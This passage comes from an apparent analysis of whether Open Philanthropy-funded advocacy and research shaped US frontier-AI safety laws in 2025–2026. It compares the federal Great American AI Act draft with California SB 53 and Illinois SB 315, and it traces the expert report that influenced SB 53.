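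The campaign did not stop the bill. On 23 July Obernolte introduced its safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. In September that act was still waiting for a committee hearing. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), so ARI had failed to remove the provision it most disliked.

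Trahan later moved closer to ARI's position. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she was rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. ARI's petitions may have influenced her, but the roundup offers another explanation, which is that she had less need of Republican votes because Democrats had just won majorities in both chambers.

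The 2026 campaign is even weaker evidence of what the known grant achieved than the 2025 campaign. Open Philanthropy awarded the grant in 2024 for two years, so the money may have run out before ARI collected any petitions. ARI may have received a renewal, but none has appeared in the public record.

There is also a question of whether success would have done good. The draft Great American AI Act was in some ways stricter than the state laws that ARI wanted to protect:

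| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | None | Every year, from 2028 | Every six months |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |
| Duration | No end date | No end date | Audits and transparency rules expire after three years |

A 30-day violation could cost a company $30 million under the federal draft and $1 million in California. If opposition to the limits on states delayed or killed the bill, developers could escape stricter rules. But if the bill passed and Congress then let it expire, the country would have lost three years of state lawmaking and might have no federal law in place. Muehlhauser had described this sign uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about whether an action helps or harms, in 2020. It applies to campaigns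 against laws as well as campaigns for them.

Other federal proposals were no closer to passing. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state laws. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass nothing significant on AI before the November elections. ARI and its allies had helped keep state laws in force, but neither side had won a federal safety law.

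### Did research have more influence?

The best-documented influence on SB 53 came from researchers. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to study how the state should regulate frontier models. The group, whose leaders came from Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published its report in June 2025. A few weeks later, Wiener expanded SB 53 to include some of the report's recommendations.

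This is much stronger evidence of influence on a bill's text than ARI has. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection matched several of the report's recommendations to parts of the bill, including public safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Encode (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, also announced that the July amendments drew on the report.

Lawmakers did not follow all of the advice. The experts stressed independent evaluation, but the final version of SB 53 did not require audits. They also warned against using company size to decide which developers to cover, because small firms can build dangerous models, yet the bill applies its main duties only to companies with high revenue. Business groups cited this warning from the report to argue against the bill.

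The experts also had an advantage few researchers have, because the governor who would decide whether to sign the bill had asked for their views. No known Open Philanthropy grant paid for the report, so the funder can't claim it as a success of its research programme. It also can't claim Encode's work as a success of its advocacy.

Open Philanthropy's own research grantees have fewer demonstrable results. The committee's analysis of SB 53 quotes a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and cites the center's public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Open Philanthropy had funded the center, so the people advising lawmakers did use a grantee's work. But they used it to explain the dangers of AI, and it doesn't seem to have changed any of the bill's provisions.

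The definition of a frontier model may be another case. Both California bills set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations (roughly, additions and multiplications) used to train the model. Open Philanthropy had paid GovAI for a workshop on computing power in 2022, well before either bill. Such research plausibly made lawmakers more comfortable with measuring AI models this way. But the committee traces the bill's scope to SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act and the experts' report, and mentions no work by GovAI.

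The licensing proposals from RAND's staff are easier to judge, because none of the three state laws requires a licence. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. There is no direct evidence that RAND's proposals made milder rules look reasonable by comparison, though they may have.

Illinois now requires independent audits. Muehlhauser had proposed a form of them in 2023, and the Center for AI Policy had included them in its model law, but that doesn't show that Illinois lawmakers took the idea from either. SB 1047 had also included audits, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as modelled in large part on earlier safety laws in New York and California.

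Research can also take much longer than a campaign to have an effect. The Senate answered ARI's request a month later, so it is at least clear which decision ARI wanted to influence. A GovAI paper might shape a law five years after publication through an official who read it but no longer remembers where the idea came from. Research is therefore more likely than advocacy to receive too little credit, but claims about its influence are also harder to disprove.
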